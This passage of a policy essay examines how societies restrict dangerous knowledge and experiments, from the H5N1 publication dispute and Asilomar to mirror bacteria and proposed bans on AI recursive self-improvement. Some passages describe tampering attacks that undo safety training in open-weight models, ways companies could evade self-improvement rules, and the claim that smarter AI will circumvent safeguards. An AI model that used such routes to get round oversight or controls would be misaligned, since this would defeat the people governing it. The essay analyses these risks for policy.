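Taubenberger and colleagues also reported that "no adverse events" had occurred. This is weak evidence that publication was safe. If publishing the genome created a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 93 per cent chance of seven years without one. If such a catastrophe killed ten million people, that risk would amount to an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Jeffery Taubenberger had also led work on the 1918 virus, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its value.

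Some of the benefits did not depend on a public genome. Doctors in 2009 gave antibiotics early because studies of tissue from 1918 victims had shown how often bacterial pneumonia followed the flu. The experiments on immunity took place in laboratories the government already regulated, and vetted scientists could presumably have done them under Kurzweil and Joy's scheme. But openness had a wider benefit. Taubenberger and colleagues credit the 1918 project with encouraging the rapid growth of public databases of influenza genomes, which helped scientists respond in 2009. A rule that made secrecy normal for dangerous viruses might have slowed that growth.

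### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

A second dispute tested whether the authorities could restrict a result when they wanted to. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

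This time the NSABB voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to report the main finding, that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to release the idea as a warning and withhold the data. The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the journals and the scientists reluctantly agreed, provided there was a system for giving the missing details to health authorities and influenza researchers who needed them.

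Nobody managed to create that system. CTV News explained that withholding information for security reasons brought it under export-control laws, which in this case would have made it impossible to share the deleted data at all. The practical choice was to publish the details for everyone or keep them from almost everyone, including scientists in the countries where the virus was spreading.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that they wanted the complete papers published later. They thought this would benefit public health more than quickly publishing a partial version, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012).

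The NSABB reconsidered the following month, after the scientists had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend communicating Fouchier's results after further corrections. The majority's reasons, given in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), were that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, that knowledge of the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that censorship by the United States could damage the international cooperation that this surveillance depends on. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data could be misused directly and soon, and doubted that existing surveillance systems could detect a dangerous strain before it had spread.

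The board may have changed its mind because its members learned that the results were less dangerous than they had thought, or because they still favoured a restriction but nobody could make it work. One member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to stand by its original advice but had found it unfeasible. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, also called the reversal a practical decision. If three members had voted differently, the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been tied, so the lack of a workable system for restricting the results may well have decided the matter.

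Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the March meeting had been one-sided. He wrote that members heard how valuable the data would be for surveillance but received no briefing on how well surveillance worked. Both papers eventually appeared in full. The majority and minority agreed on the critical need for a secure way to share sensitive results, and the board repeated its earlier advice that institutions should identify such research at the start, not when a manuscript is ready. US policy moved in that direction, and Epstein describes a series of rules and funding pauses that apply before the experiments begin.

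### Rediscovery

Even a well-kept secret may not last, because other people can discover the same thing. The US government tested this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. The name referred to the unknown number of countries that might follow the first nuclear powers.

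According to the National Security Archive's (2025) account of the experiment, two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began work in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them the next year. None of them could look at classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they could not tell from a member's expression whether they were on the right track. After about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. A weapons expert at the laboratory told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

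The experiment shows that hiding a design does not keep it from capable people for long once the underlying science is public. But the participants were unusually capable, in the top quarter of American physics PhDs by the laboratory's estimate, and they could use its computers. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also already knew that a bomb was possible, an idea hazard that had been public since 1945.

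The design did not give anyone a bomb either. A plant to produce the plutonium would have cost about $60 million, and the National Security Archive considers access to such material still the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Kurzweil and Joy argued that viruses have no such barrier. If they are right, biology has to rely more on secrecy than nuclear policy does, and the rediscovery of withheld information matters more.

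How soon others rediscover a withheld result varies. Recovering the 1918 genome took nearly a decade, from the first fragments to the complete sequence, and depended on preserved tissue from a few victims. Few groups could have repeated that quickly. The H5N1 experiments, by contrast, used well-known techniques, and the NSABB expected other laboratories to consider similar work, so withholding results like these mainly delays rediscovery.

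Faster research shortens the time a withheld result stays hidden. If automation sped up other sciences two- or threefold, as Davidson expects it to speed up AI research, a result that would have stayed hidden for three years would stay hidden for 12 to 18 months. The same would apply to any limits on publishing AI research. The delay is still worth having if people use it to build a defence.

### One dissenter is enough

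A secret also fails if any one of the people who know it decides to reveal it. Suppose that N people hold a dangerous result, that each has a probability p of releasing it, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 holders of a dangerous result each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance of release is therefore about 64 per cent.

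| Number of holders | Chance of release if each has a 5% chance | Chance of release if each has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

The formula comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which argues that even careful, well-meaning holders can release something harmful. Suppose each holder wants what is best for everyone and separately estimates whether releasing the result would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If any holder can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more mistaken that person is likely to be.

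In their example, releasing the information would do harm equal to the typical error in the holders' estimates (one standard deviation). Each holder then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking release is beneficial. With four holders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent.

Both scientists and governments have tried to withhold dangerous nuclear information. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that others were finding the same thing. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which helped to start the British bomb project. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together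 and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be slower to act alone. The holders could discuss the decision and follow the group's judgement. If they cannot talk, each can allow for the problem by imagining that everyone else has considered the question and decided against release. In one of their models, a holder who shares a secret with three others should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the estimate's error. But discussion may spread the information, and a scientist in Rotblat's position does not know who the other holders are.

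The 64 per cent figure also assumes that people decide independently. Scientists in one field talk to each other, read the same arguments and fear the same penalties, so their decisions will tend to be similar. If their decisions matched perfectly, 20 holders would be no riskier than one, and the chance of release would be 5 per cent. The true figure for such a group lies between 5 and 64 per cent. A blog essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, disputes the moral and observes that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. A lone dissenter is sometimes right. The formula gives the chance that a secret gets out, and whether that is a bad thing depends on the secret.

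A letter leaked during the H5N1 dispute. Osterholm sent his complaint to an official and copied it to the 21-member board and its staff, and someone soon emailed it anonymously to the news desks of *Science* and *Nature*. The letter contained no dangerous data, and people guard the details of a pathogen more carefully than a colleague's complaints. Still, it leaked from a group about the size of the one in the example.

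### What defenders lose

Sharing the details with trusted users is meant to let defenders keep using them, but each new recipient could leak them. Careful vetting might cut each person's chance of releasing the information from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With 20 recipients, the total risk would then be below 10 per cent. With one recipient at each of 100 laboratories and health agencies, it would be 39 per cent. Having fewer recipients lowers the risk of a leak but leaves more defenders without the information.

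How much they lose is disputed. *Gain-of-Function Research* collects doubts about how useful the H5N1 papers were to public health. A natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory ones, surveillance might be too weak to catch it in time, and vaccine makers were unlikely to stockpile a product in advance. If these critics are right, deleting the details would have done very little harm to public health.

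The 1918 case, however, is evidence against making scientists prove a need before they get access. Fauci and Gerberding justified publication mainly by the threat from H5N1, but the clearest benefit came four years later, in a pandemic caused by a different virus that nobody had foreseen. A gatekeeper who released the genome only for a demonstrated need would have had to judge requests without knowing that pandemic was coming. Need-to-know rules work best when the need is predictable, and in research it often isn't. This is a reason to restrict only the few items whose misuse would be catastrophic, and to give qualified scientists access without making them prove a specific use.

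### Removing hazardous text from AI training data

Developers can also withhold dangerous information from AI models. A language model learns from a large collection of text, and if that text includes dangerous biology, the model can explain it to anyone who asks. Developers usually train the finished model to refuse such requests, but the knowledge stays inside it. They could instead remove the dangerous text before training, so that the model never learns it.

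This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone can then download and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies, just as nobody could recall the 1918 genome. A company that keeps its weights private can at least watch how people use the model and block dangerous requests.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing dangerous text from a model's training data works. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One learned from the full collection, and others from versions without documents related to biological threats.

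The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms drawn from a set of 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of the collection passed this search. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the remaining documents and select which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, about 8 per cent of the main collection.

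O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless but cover knowledge close to that needed for biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on this test, while random guessing should score 25. To correct for this, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model does not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

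The filtered models also resisted tampering. Users can retrain an open-weight model on new text, and earlier research had undone other safeguards within several hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted substantially when retrained on biological text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects, quickly wore off even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Filtering withstood this retraining because the model had no hidden knowledge to recover.

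But a model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered the questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, and the two methods together gave the broadest protection, though no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this brought no clear improvement and often raised their scores on the test.

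Filtering does not stop a model that can search the web from fetching whatever is public, including the 1918 flu genome. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could run the same search without AI, so the model may add little, although a capable model could still explain what it found. Filtering is therefore most useful for information that is hard to find elsewhere, and it becomes less useful each time a journal publishes a dangerous result.

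The experiment also used small models, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of that size. They tested single answers to questions, not long projects, and they acknowledge that a multiple-choice test does not directly measure the ability to cause biological harm. Their longest tampering attempts took about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded attacker could try much harder. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their own training data by then, but none had said exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the method protects the models that most people use.

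Experiments on small models also cannot show whether a model that reasons well could work out what the filter removed. In the Nth Country Experiment, three good physicists reconstructed a secret design from the public science around it, which is a reason to expect that such a model sometimes could. Bostrom's distinction between data and ideas suggests what it might fail to recover. A model cannot derive the exact genome sequence of a particular virus from textbook biology, because someone has to measure it. A method that follows from general principles is easier to derive again, and removing those principles too would make the model useless for medicine. Filtering is therefore likely to protect specific data for longer than ideas, and to protect ideas less well as models improve.

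For models that stay on a company's own computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the dangerous material and keeping that material in a separate database, which the model could access only when a trusted user is using it. The NSABB lacked a similar arrangement in 2012. A vaccine researcher could get full answers that other customers could not, and the company could close misused accounts. The company would still have to decide whom to trust, and the database would be an obvious target for thieves.

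## Giving up specific designs and experiments

A dangerous design can leak even if the people who have it withhold it. Scientists and engineers can instead agree not to build a certain thing or run a certain experiment, and continue with the rest of their field's work. There is then no finished design to steal. But everyone who could break the agreement has to keep it, and the rule has to describe what is forbidden clearly enough that people know when they are about to do it.

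### The Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil took his main example from the nanotechnologists. In February 1999 twelve people met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for molecular manufacturing, which would build products to atomic precision. They included Eric Drexler, who had developed the field's founding ideas, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Joy joined a later discussion in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute published the June 2000 version, whose central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

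Several design rules support this kind of relinquishment. A machine should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it stops working if it escapes. It should have an expiry date, and replicating systems should leave a record of what they copy. If a machine carries its own plans, engineers should encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. This guards against evolution, which needs copies that differ slightly from the original but still work.

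A later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), defined an autonomous replicator more exactly, as a device that contains the machinery to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to read them. An engineer with the plans could usually tell whether a machine met this definition.

Jacobstein also argued that industry would lose very little by following the rule. Drexler's first proposal, in 1986, had relied on self-contained replicators, but by 2004 he and Chris Phoenix had concluded that manufacturing did not need them. Specialised tools fixed inside a factory could make the same products and would be inert if removed.

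### The broadcast architecture

Some designs might still need machines that copy themselves. Merkle's broadcast architecture allows this but keeps the instructions outside the machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes separating the computer from the constructor. A central computer, ideally large and under human control, stores the plans. The constructor is a tiny remote-controlled arm that can follow simple commands but has no record of what it is building.

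The computer sends a command, perhaps as a pulse of pressure, and the arm carries it out and waits for the next. After enough commands, it has built a second arm. Both arms then receive the same signal and build two more, and the number of arms keeps doubling for as long as the operators want. When there are enough, the operators change the signal and the arms all start making products.

Freitas and Merkle compare the broadcast architecture to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. But Kurzweil called the architecture impossible in biology. The two statements are compatible because ribosomes depend on instructions from elsewhere in the cell, while the cell carries its own genome wherever it goes. Nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology in this respect.

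The main benefit of making replicators depend on a broadcast is that operators can stop an accident by switching off the transmitter. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006) cites an estimate by Robert Freitas that a replicator would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, one machine becomes about a thousand in 17 minutes, so a swarm of self-contained replicators could recover from the loss of 99.9 per cent of its members in the same time. Replicators that depend on a broadcast all stop when it stops, including the ones nobody has found.

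The architecture offers much less protection against sabotage, and Kurzweil describes how each safeguard could fail. The machine is designed to discard its copying codes after use, but an attacker could alter it to keep them and pass them on. Engineers could give the machine too little memory to hold the full code, but the attacker could add more. Encryption with a time limit might help, but people had already defeated similar protection on music files. An attacker could also build another transmitter without altering the machines.

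In a lecture, Kurzweil (2006) said he thought accidents were the smaller danger, because anything deadly on a massive scale would have to be exquisitely engineered for a destructive goal. If so, the broadcast architecture mainly addresses the less likely disaster. Kurzweil also wanted two exceptions to the Foresight rule, for probes sent to other planetary systems and for defensive machines that might one day have to multiply in the wild. The exception for defence would weaken the rule considerably, because someone would then hold working designs for free-living replicators, and safety would again depend on keeping those designs secret.

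The Foresight Institute argued against a total ban on nanotechnology, warning that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. That reasoning applies equally to the institute's own narrow rule, since one free-living replicator could be enough for a catastrophe. The narrow rule has the advantage that the law-abiding majority keeps the technology and can use it to build defences.

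Nobody has yet had a strong reason to break the rule, because nobody knows how to build such a machine. The nanotechnology company Zyvex endorsed the guidelines in 2000, and according to Freitas and Merkle, its chief executive wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow them. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The guidelines are a good example of how to draft a narrow rule, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people would follow one.

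### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Biologists have held back from some experiments that they could already do. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the resulting "recombinant DNA". The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

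In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by Berg asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Most molecular biology could continue, and researchers could tell from an experiment's plan whether the request covered it.

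The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded containment, meaning stricter safeguards for riskier experiments. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed protective cabinets or sealed rooms, and often weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. One such strain needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply, much like the artificial vitamins in the Foresight guidelines. The conference still advised against a few experiments, including some with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

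In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as evidence showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Privately funded scientists did not have to follow the rules, but Jacobstein notes that they kept submitting their plans for review. Researchers in the field produced human insulin within a few years of the conference.

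Asilomar is better evidence than the Foresight guidelines because scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do and could do. This was easier because relatively few laboratories had the technique, and most of them depended on public grants and on journals that could refuse their papers. The pause was also short and was due to end when scientists met to discuss how to resume. Graded containment then gave them a lawful way to do nearly everything they wanted, so they had little reason to cheat.

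It is harder to say how much harm the line prevented, and it may have prevented none if the deferred experiments were mostly safe. The conference also concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons aside. Kurzweil thought the Asilomar guidelines had worked well for more than a quarter of a century, but pointed out that a bioterrorist does not need to follow them. He still accepted that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" like this one might occasionally be necessary.

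### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since proposed giving up mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, called in the journal *Science* for nobody to create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

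Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria with molecules that fit the bacteria's own. Many of those molecules would not fit mirror bacteria, just as a right hand does not fit a left glove, so mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably struggle to attack them too. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through the environment, and nobody would be able to remove them.

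No one can test this directly without making the organism, so the case depends on inference from known biology. Some immune defences might still work, and a mirror bacterium might grow poorly because much of the available food has the wrong handedness. The scientists considered these possibilities and still judged the danger serious. They thought the organism was at least a decade away, which left time to agree on a rule before any laboratory or company had invested much in work the rule would forbid. AI could shorten that period if it speeds up biological research.

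The proposal keeps most of the known benefits by allowing work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But a mirror bacterium would be the result of many harmless steps, some of them useful in their own right. A mirror ribosome, for instance, could produce mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Scientists have disagreed about whether to stop there or later. Stopping earlier gives more warning, but it rules out more useful work and makes the limit harder to defend.

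In 2026 the call is still voluntary, and no treaty deals specifically with mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one made out of curiosity. For now, whether anyone makes one depends on the choices of researchers and their funders, and on how hard the work is.

### What makes a narrow line hold

These cases suggest four conditions. First, a rule needs a clear definition, so that people can apply it to a plan before they act. Berg's committee named particular combinations of DNA, and Jacobstein's two-part test separates a replicator from a factory tool. If a definition depends on what a thing might eventually lead to, honest people can disagree about whether they have broken the rule, and a dishonest person can exploit the disagreement.

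A rule against a specific design or experiment should cover something few people are able to do, because the chance that someone breaks it rises with the number who could, as with secrets. How much this matters depends on the damage a single breach can do. A biologist who ignored the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments would probably have done no harm, but a laboratory that released a mirror bacterium might do irreparable harm. The mirror-life proposal therefore needs much better compliance than the moratorium did, and needs it while few laboratories are close to being able to make the organism.

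Giving up a design or experiment also requires that people lose little by it. A factory can still make its products without free-living replicators, and a chemist can still develop mirror drugs without making mirror organisms. When the forbidden thing is the most profitable part of a field, every participant has a reason to reinterpret the rule, and those who keep to it fall behind.

Finally, a breach has to be detectable, preferably before it does any damage. In the 1970s most biologists wanted to publish their results, so publication would have revealed a breach. Making a mirror bacterium would probably take years of specialised chemistry, which suppliers and colleagues could notice. A small change to the memory of a nanomachine would be much harder to detect, which is one reason the broadcast architecture would offer so little protection against a saboteur.

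### A ban on recursive self-improvement

The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) looks like a narrow restriction on AI. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the ban as temporary. In form, the ban resembles the 1974 moratorium, which also stopped certain work until people had agreed on safeguards.

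Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, posted "Ban RSI" in early November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would address only RSI and might win some Republican support. Del Schlangen describes the proposal in a critical article for the libertarian magazine Reason.

When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the wider Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he had introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders. Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The bill comes closest to a definition where it forbids the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. But the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that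 description, the leading companies' existing models already have the forbidden capacity.

Schlangen opposes the bill, but this criticism relies on the sponsors' own words and is hard to dismiss. It matters less for the wider Act, which would pause advanced AI development anyway, but it is a serious problem for a skinny bill, whose appeal is that it would stop one dangerous process and leave ordinary AI work alone.

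It is doubtful that anyone can separate recursive self-improvement (RSI) from ordinary AI development. AI already writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. Suppose that an engineer asks an AI agent to make a training program run 5 per cent faster. The new code could help to train a medical model, a cheaper chatbot or the agent's own successor, and no one could tell which from the code. RSI is a loop of many such tasks, most of them ordinary software engineering. A company therefore has no single experiment to cancel, and people can hand the tasks over to AI one at a time. Legislators could try to draw the line in several places.

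| Possible rule | What it would forbid today | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI in AI research | Much of the leading laboratories' daily work | Use AI in secret, or label the work as ordinary software |
| AI may do only a set share of the research | Depends on how regulators measure the share | Count the tasks differently |
| No AI may train a successor without human approval | Probably little | Have someone approve whatever the AI proposes |

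The first rule is clear but would mean giving up a great deal, including the help AI gives to safety research. The second needs a measurement that nobody can yet make reliably. METR and Tadepalli, for instance, disagree widely about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Small errors would matter most near the top of the scale, where a little more automation makes research much faster.

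Requiring human approval is the closest equivalent to the broadcast architecture, since the AI would lack something it needed to produce its successor. If people also controlled access to the computers, the rule could stop a system that began a training run on its own. That protection would be worth having, and the rule would be a small burden. But it would hardly slow a company that wanted to go faster. The pace of self-improvement depends on how much research AI systems do, and a manager's approval adds only a few hours to a training run that lasts weeks.

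AI has the advantage that fewer people could cross the line, because only a few companies can train the strongest models. But those companies have the most to lose by stopping, and they would cross it on their own computers. The redactions in METR's report suggest that the public would see little of this. A regulator could measure computing power more easily than the share of research done by AI. But a limit on computing power would apply to AI development whether or not AI does the research, so it is closer to a broad prohibition than to a narrow line.

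Kurzweil did not expect technical safeguards to work for AI. He wrote that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent" measures designed by a lesser one, and hoped instead that advanced AI would reflect the values of the society that made it. He admitted that this was vague. His claim is too sweeping, since a clever system still needs electricity and computers, but it suggests that any limit on designs or experiments has to take effect before AI is capable enough to help people evade it.

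### Dertouzos's objection

Giving up only specific designs and experiments requires people to know in advance which ones to give up. Dertouzos, in his exchange with Kurzweil, denied that they can. Past predictions offer some support for his view. Many of the fears behind the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments proved exaggerated. Kurzweil told him that nanotechnologists expected self-replicating machines to be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner, but by late 2026 nobody had built one.

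However, giving up specific designs or experiments takes less foresight than Dertouzos supposed. Berg's committee only had to decide whether a few experiments were risky enough to wait for better containment, without predicting what genetic engineering would do for medicine or farming. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria likewise make a claim about one kind of organism, and immunologists can test parts of that claim with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

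A mistaken restriction can also be easy to correct. The moratorium delayed some laboratories by seven months, and the NIH loosened its rules when the evidence changed. If mirror bacteria turn out to be harmless, scientists can make them later. Dertouzos's objection is stronger against a ban on RSI, because a mistaken ban could delay medical and scientific advances that depend on better AI, and because such a ban is the hardest to define.

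Dertouzos also argued for calm on the grounds that good and evil are in people, not in their tools, so the ratio of good to evil uses stays about the same as technology advances. Even if that is true, the ratio does not measure how much damage each evil use can do. If one user in a million is malicious, a million axes might lead to one murder, while a million kits for making a contagious pathogen might lead to a pandemic. Accidents can also cause harm without any malicious user.

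In the end Dertouzos accepted ethical guidelines and regulatory oversight as partial remedies. In doing so he conceded much of the case for narrow lines, because a guideline against building something is a judgement made in advance. He preferred to learn by trying things, and wrote that "the best way to forecast the future is to build it". That is good advice for products a company can withdraw, but nobody could withdraw a free-living replicator or a mirror bacterium after a bad result.

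## Building defences before they are needed

A defence can still protect people after one person reveals a dangerous secret or one laboratory ignores a ban on an experiment, because it does not depend on the attacker's cooperation. Clean air, for example, makes a school safer from an engineered virus even if the person who made the virus broke a rule to do so. But someone has to pay for the defence years before anyone needs it, and has to guess which threats it will need to stop.

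### Kurzweil's immune system

Kurzweil's hope for defence came from experience with computer viruses, the one kind of artificial replicator that people already lived with. When viruses first appeared, alarmists predicted that they would grow stealthier and more sophisticated until networks became useless. They did grow more sophisticated and caused billions of dollars of damage, but Kurzweil (2006), in *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, pointed out that nobody had taken the internet down "for even a few seconds". He put the benefits of decentralised electronic communication at hundreds of times the harm from viruses.

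Kurzweil credited what he called an evolving immune system. When a new computer virus appears, programmers study it and send out a remedy within hours or days. He thought this worked so well partly because nobody regulated it. Programmers need no licence, and a company can release a new antivirus product without permission, so defenders can move as fast as attackers and use the same tools.

In biology, defenders are slower than attackers because a company must take a new drug through years of trials for the US Food and Drug Administration, while a bioterrorist can ignore the agency. Kurzweil, who sat on a group that advised the US Army, said the Army was very worried that nobody could test treatments for biological weapons under the normal rules.

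The "new Manhattan Project" he wanted against viruses would build a rapid-response system. Scientists would sequence a new virus within days, design a drug against it using RNA interference (short pieces of RNA that switch off chosen genes), and quickly manufacture the drug in bulk. He believed the technology of 2005 was good enough and only the organisation was missing.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested this idea. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine. It used messenger RNA, not RNA interference, but the design step was as quick as Kurzweil had hoped. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines of this type that December. In between, companies had to test them on tens of thousands of volunteers and build up production, whereas a programmer can test a software patch in an afternoon and copy it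 for nothing. Lighter regulation might have saved some of those months, but not most, because companies still had to find out whether the vaccines worked in people.

### Joy's case against shields

Joy had seen a problem with the comparison five years before Kurzweil's lecture. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that a replicating program can at worst disable a machine or take down a network, while replicators in the physical world could do substantial physical damage. A dead patient can't be restored from a backup the way an infected computer can.

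His main example of a failed shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions about the plan. Clarke thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that the idea of a shield over the whole country was nonsense. If an enemy fires 10,000 warheads and the shield stops 97 per cent, 300 still arrive. Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles.

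Joy thought a shield against nanotechnology would be dangerous too. Drexler had proposed filling the environment with tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, as an immune system does. Joy objected that nothing could stop this shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He concluded that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were too powerful for anyone to build shields in time, and that building the shields would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat.

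Kurzweil conceded a good deal of this. In the same lecture he described an attacker who spreads replicators through the living world so thinly that nobody notices, using about one carbon atom in a thousand trillion. On a signal, they start multiplying where they are. Kurzweil estimated that they would destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes, which would leave no time to design a response. The defence would have to be in place everywhere beforehand and be able to multiply. He admitted that such a defence would look just like the first stage of the attack.

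He answered that people also risk autoimmune disease, yet nobody would survive long without an immune system. That is a good reason to want a defence, but a self-replicating shield for the whole biosphere would have to work the first time. Evolution refined the human immune system over hundreds of millions of years, during which countless animals died of its mistakes.

Joy's objections apply to some defences much more than others. Only a defence that acts by itself can attack the wrong target, so that objection does not apply to air filters. Imperfect defences are also more useful against disease than against warheads, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three, the defences only have to prevent a little more than two thirds of infections. If cleaner air halves transmission and vaccines cut the rest by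 40 per cent, each patient infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out even though neither defence blocks more than half of transmission. Joy extended his argument to genetic engineering in a single sentence, and it is weak there. His point about time is stronger, but starting earlier reduces that problem.

### Getting the order right

Bostrom named the idea of starting earlier "differential technological development" in his paper *Existential Risks* (2002). It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently block a useful technology, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

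Small changes in timing can be enough to have a defence ready when it is needed. If a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is twelve years away, people will be exposed for two years. Delaying the weapon by one year and bringing the defence forward by one year closes the gap. Withholding a result or postponing an experiment can therefore be useful even if the delay is short.

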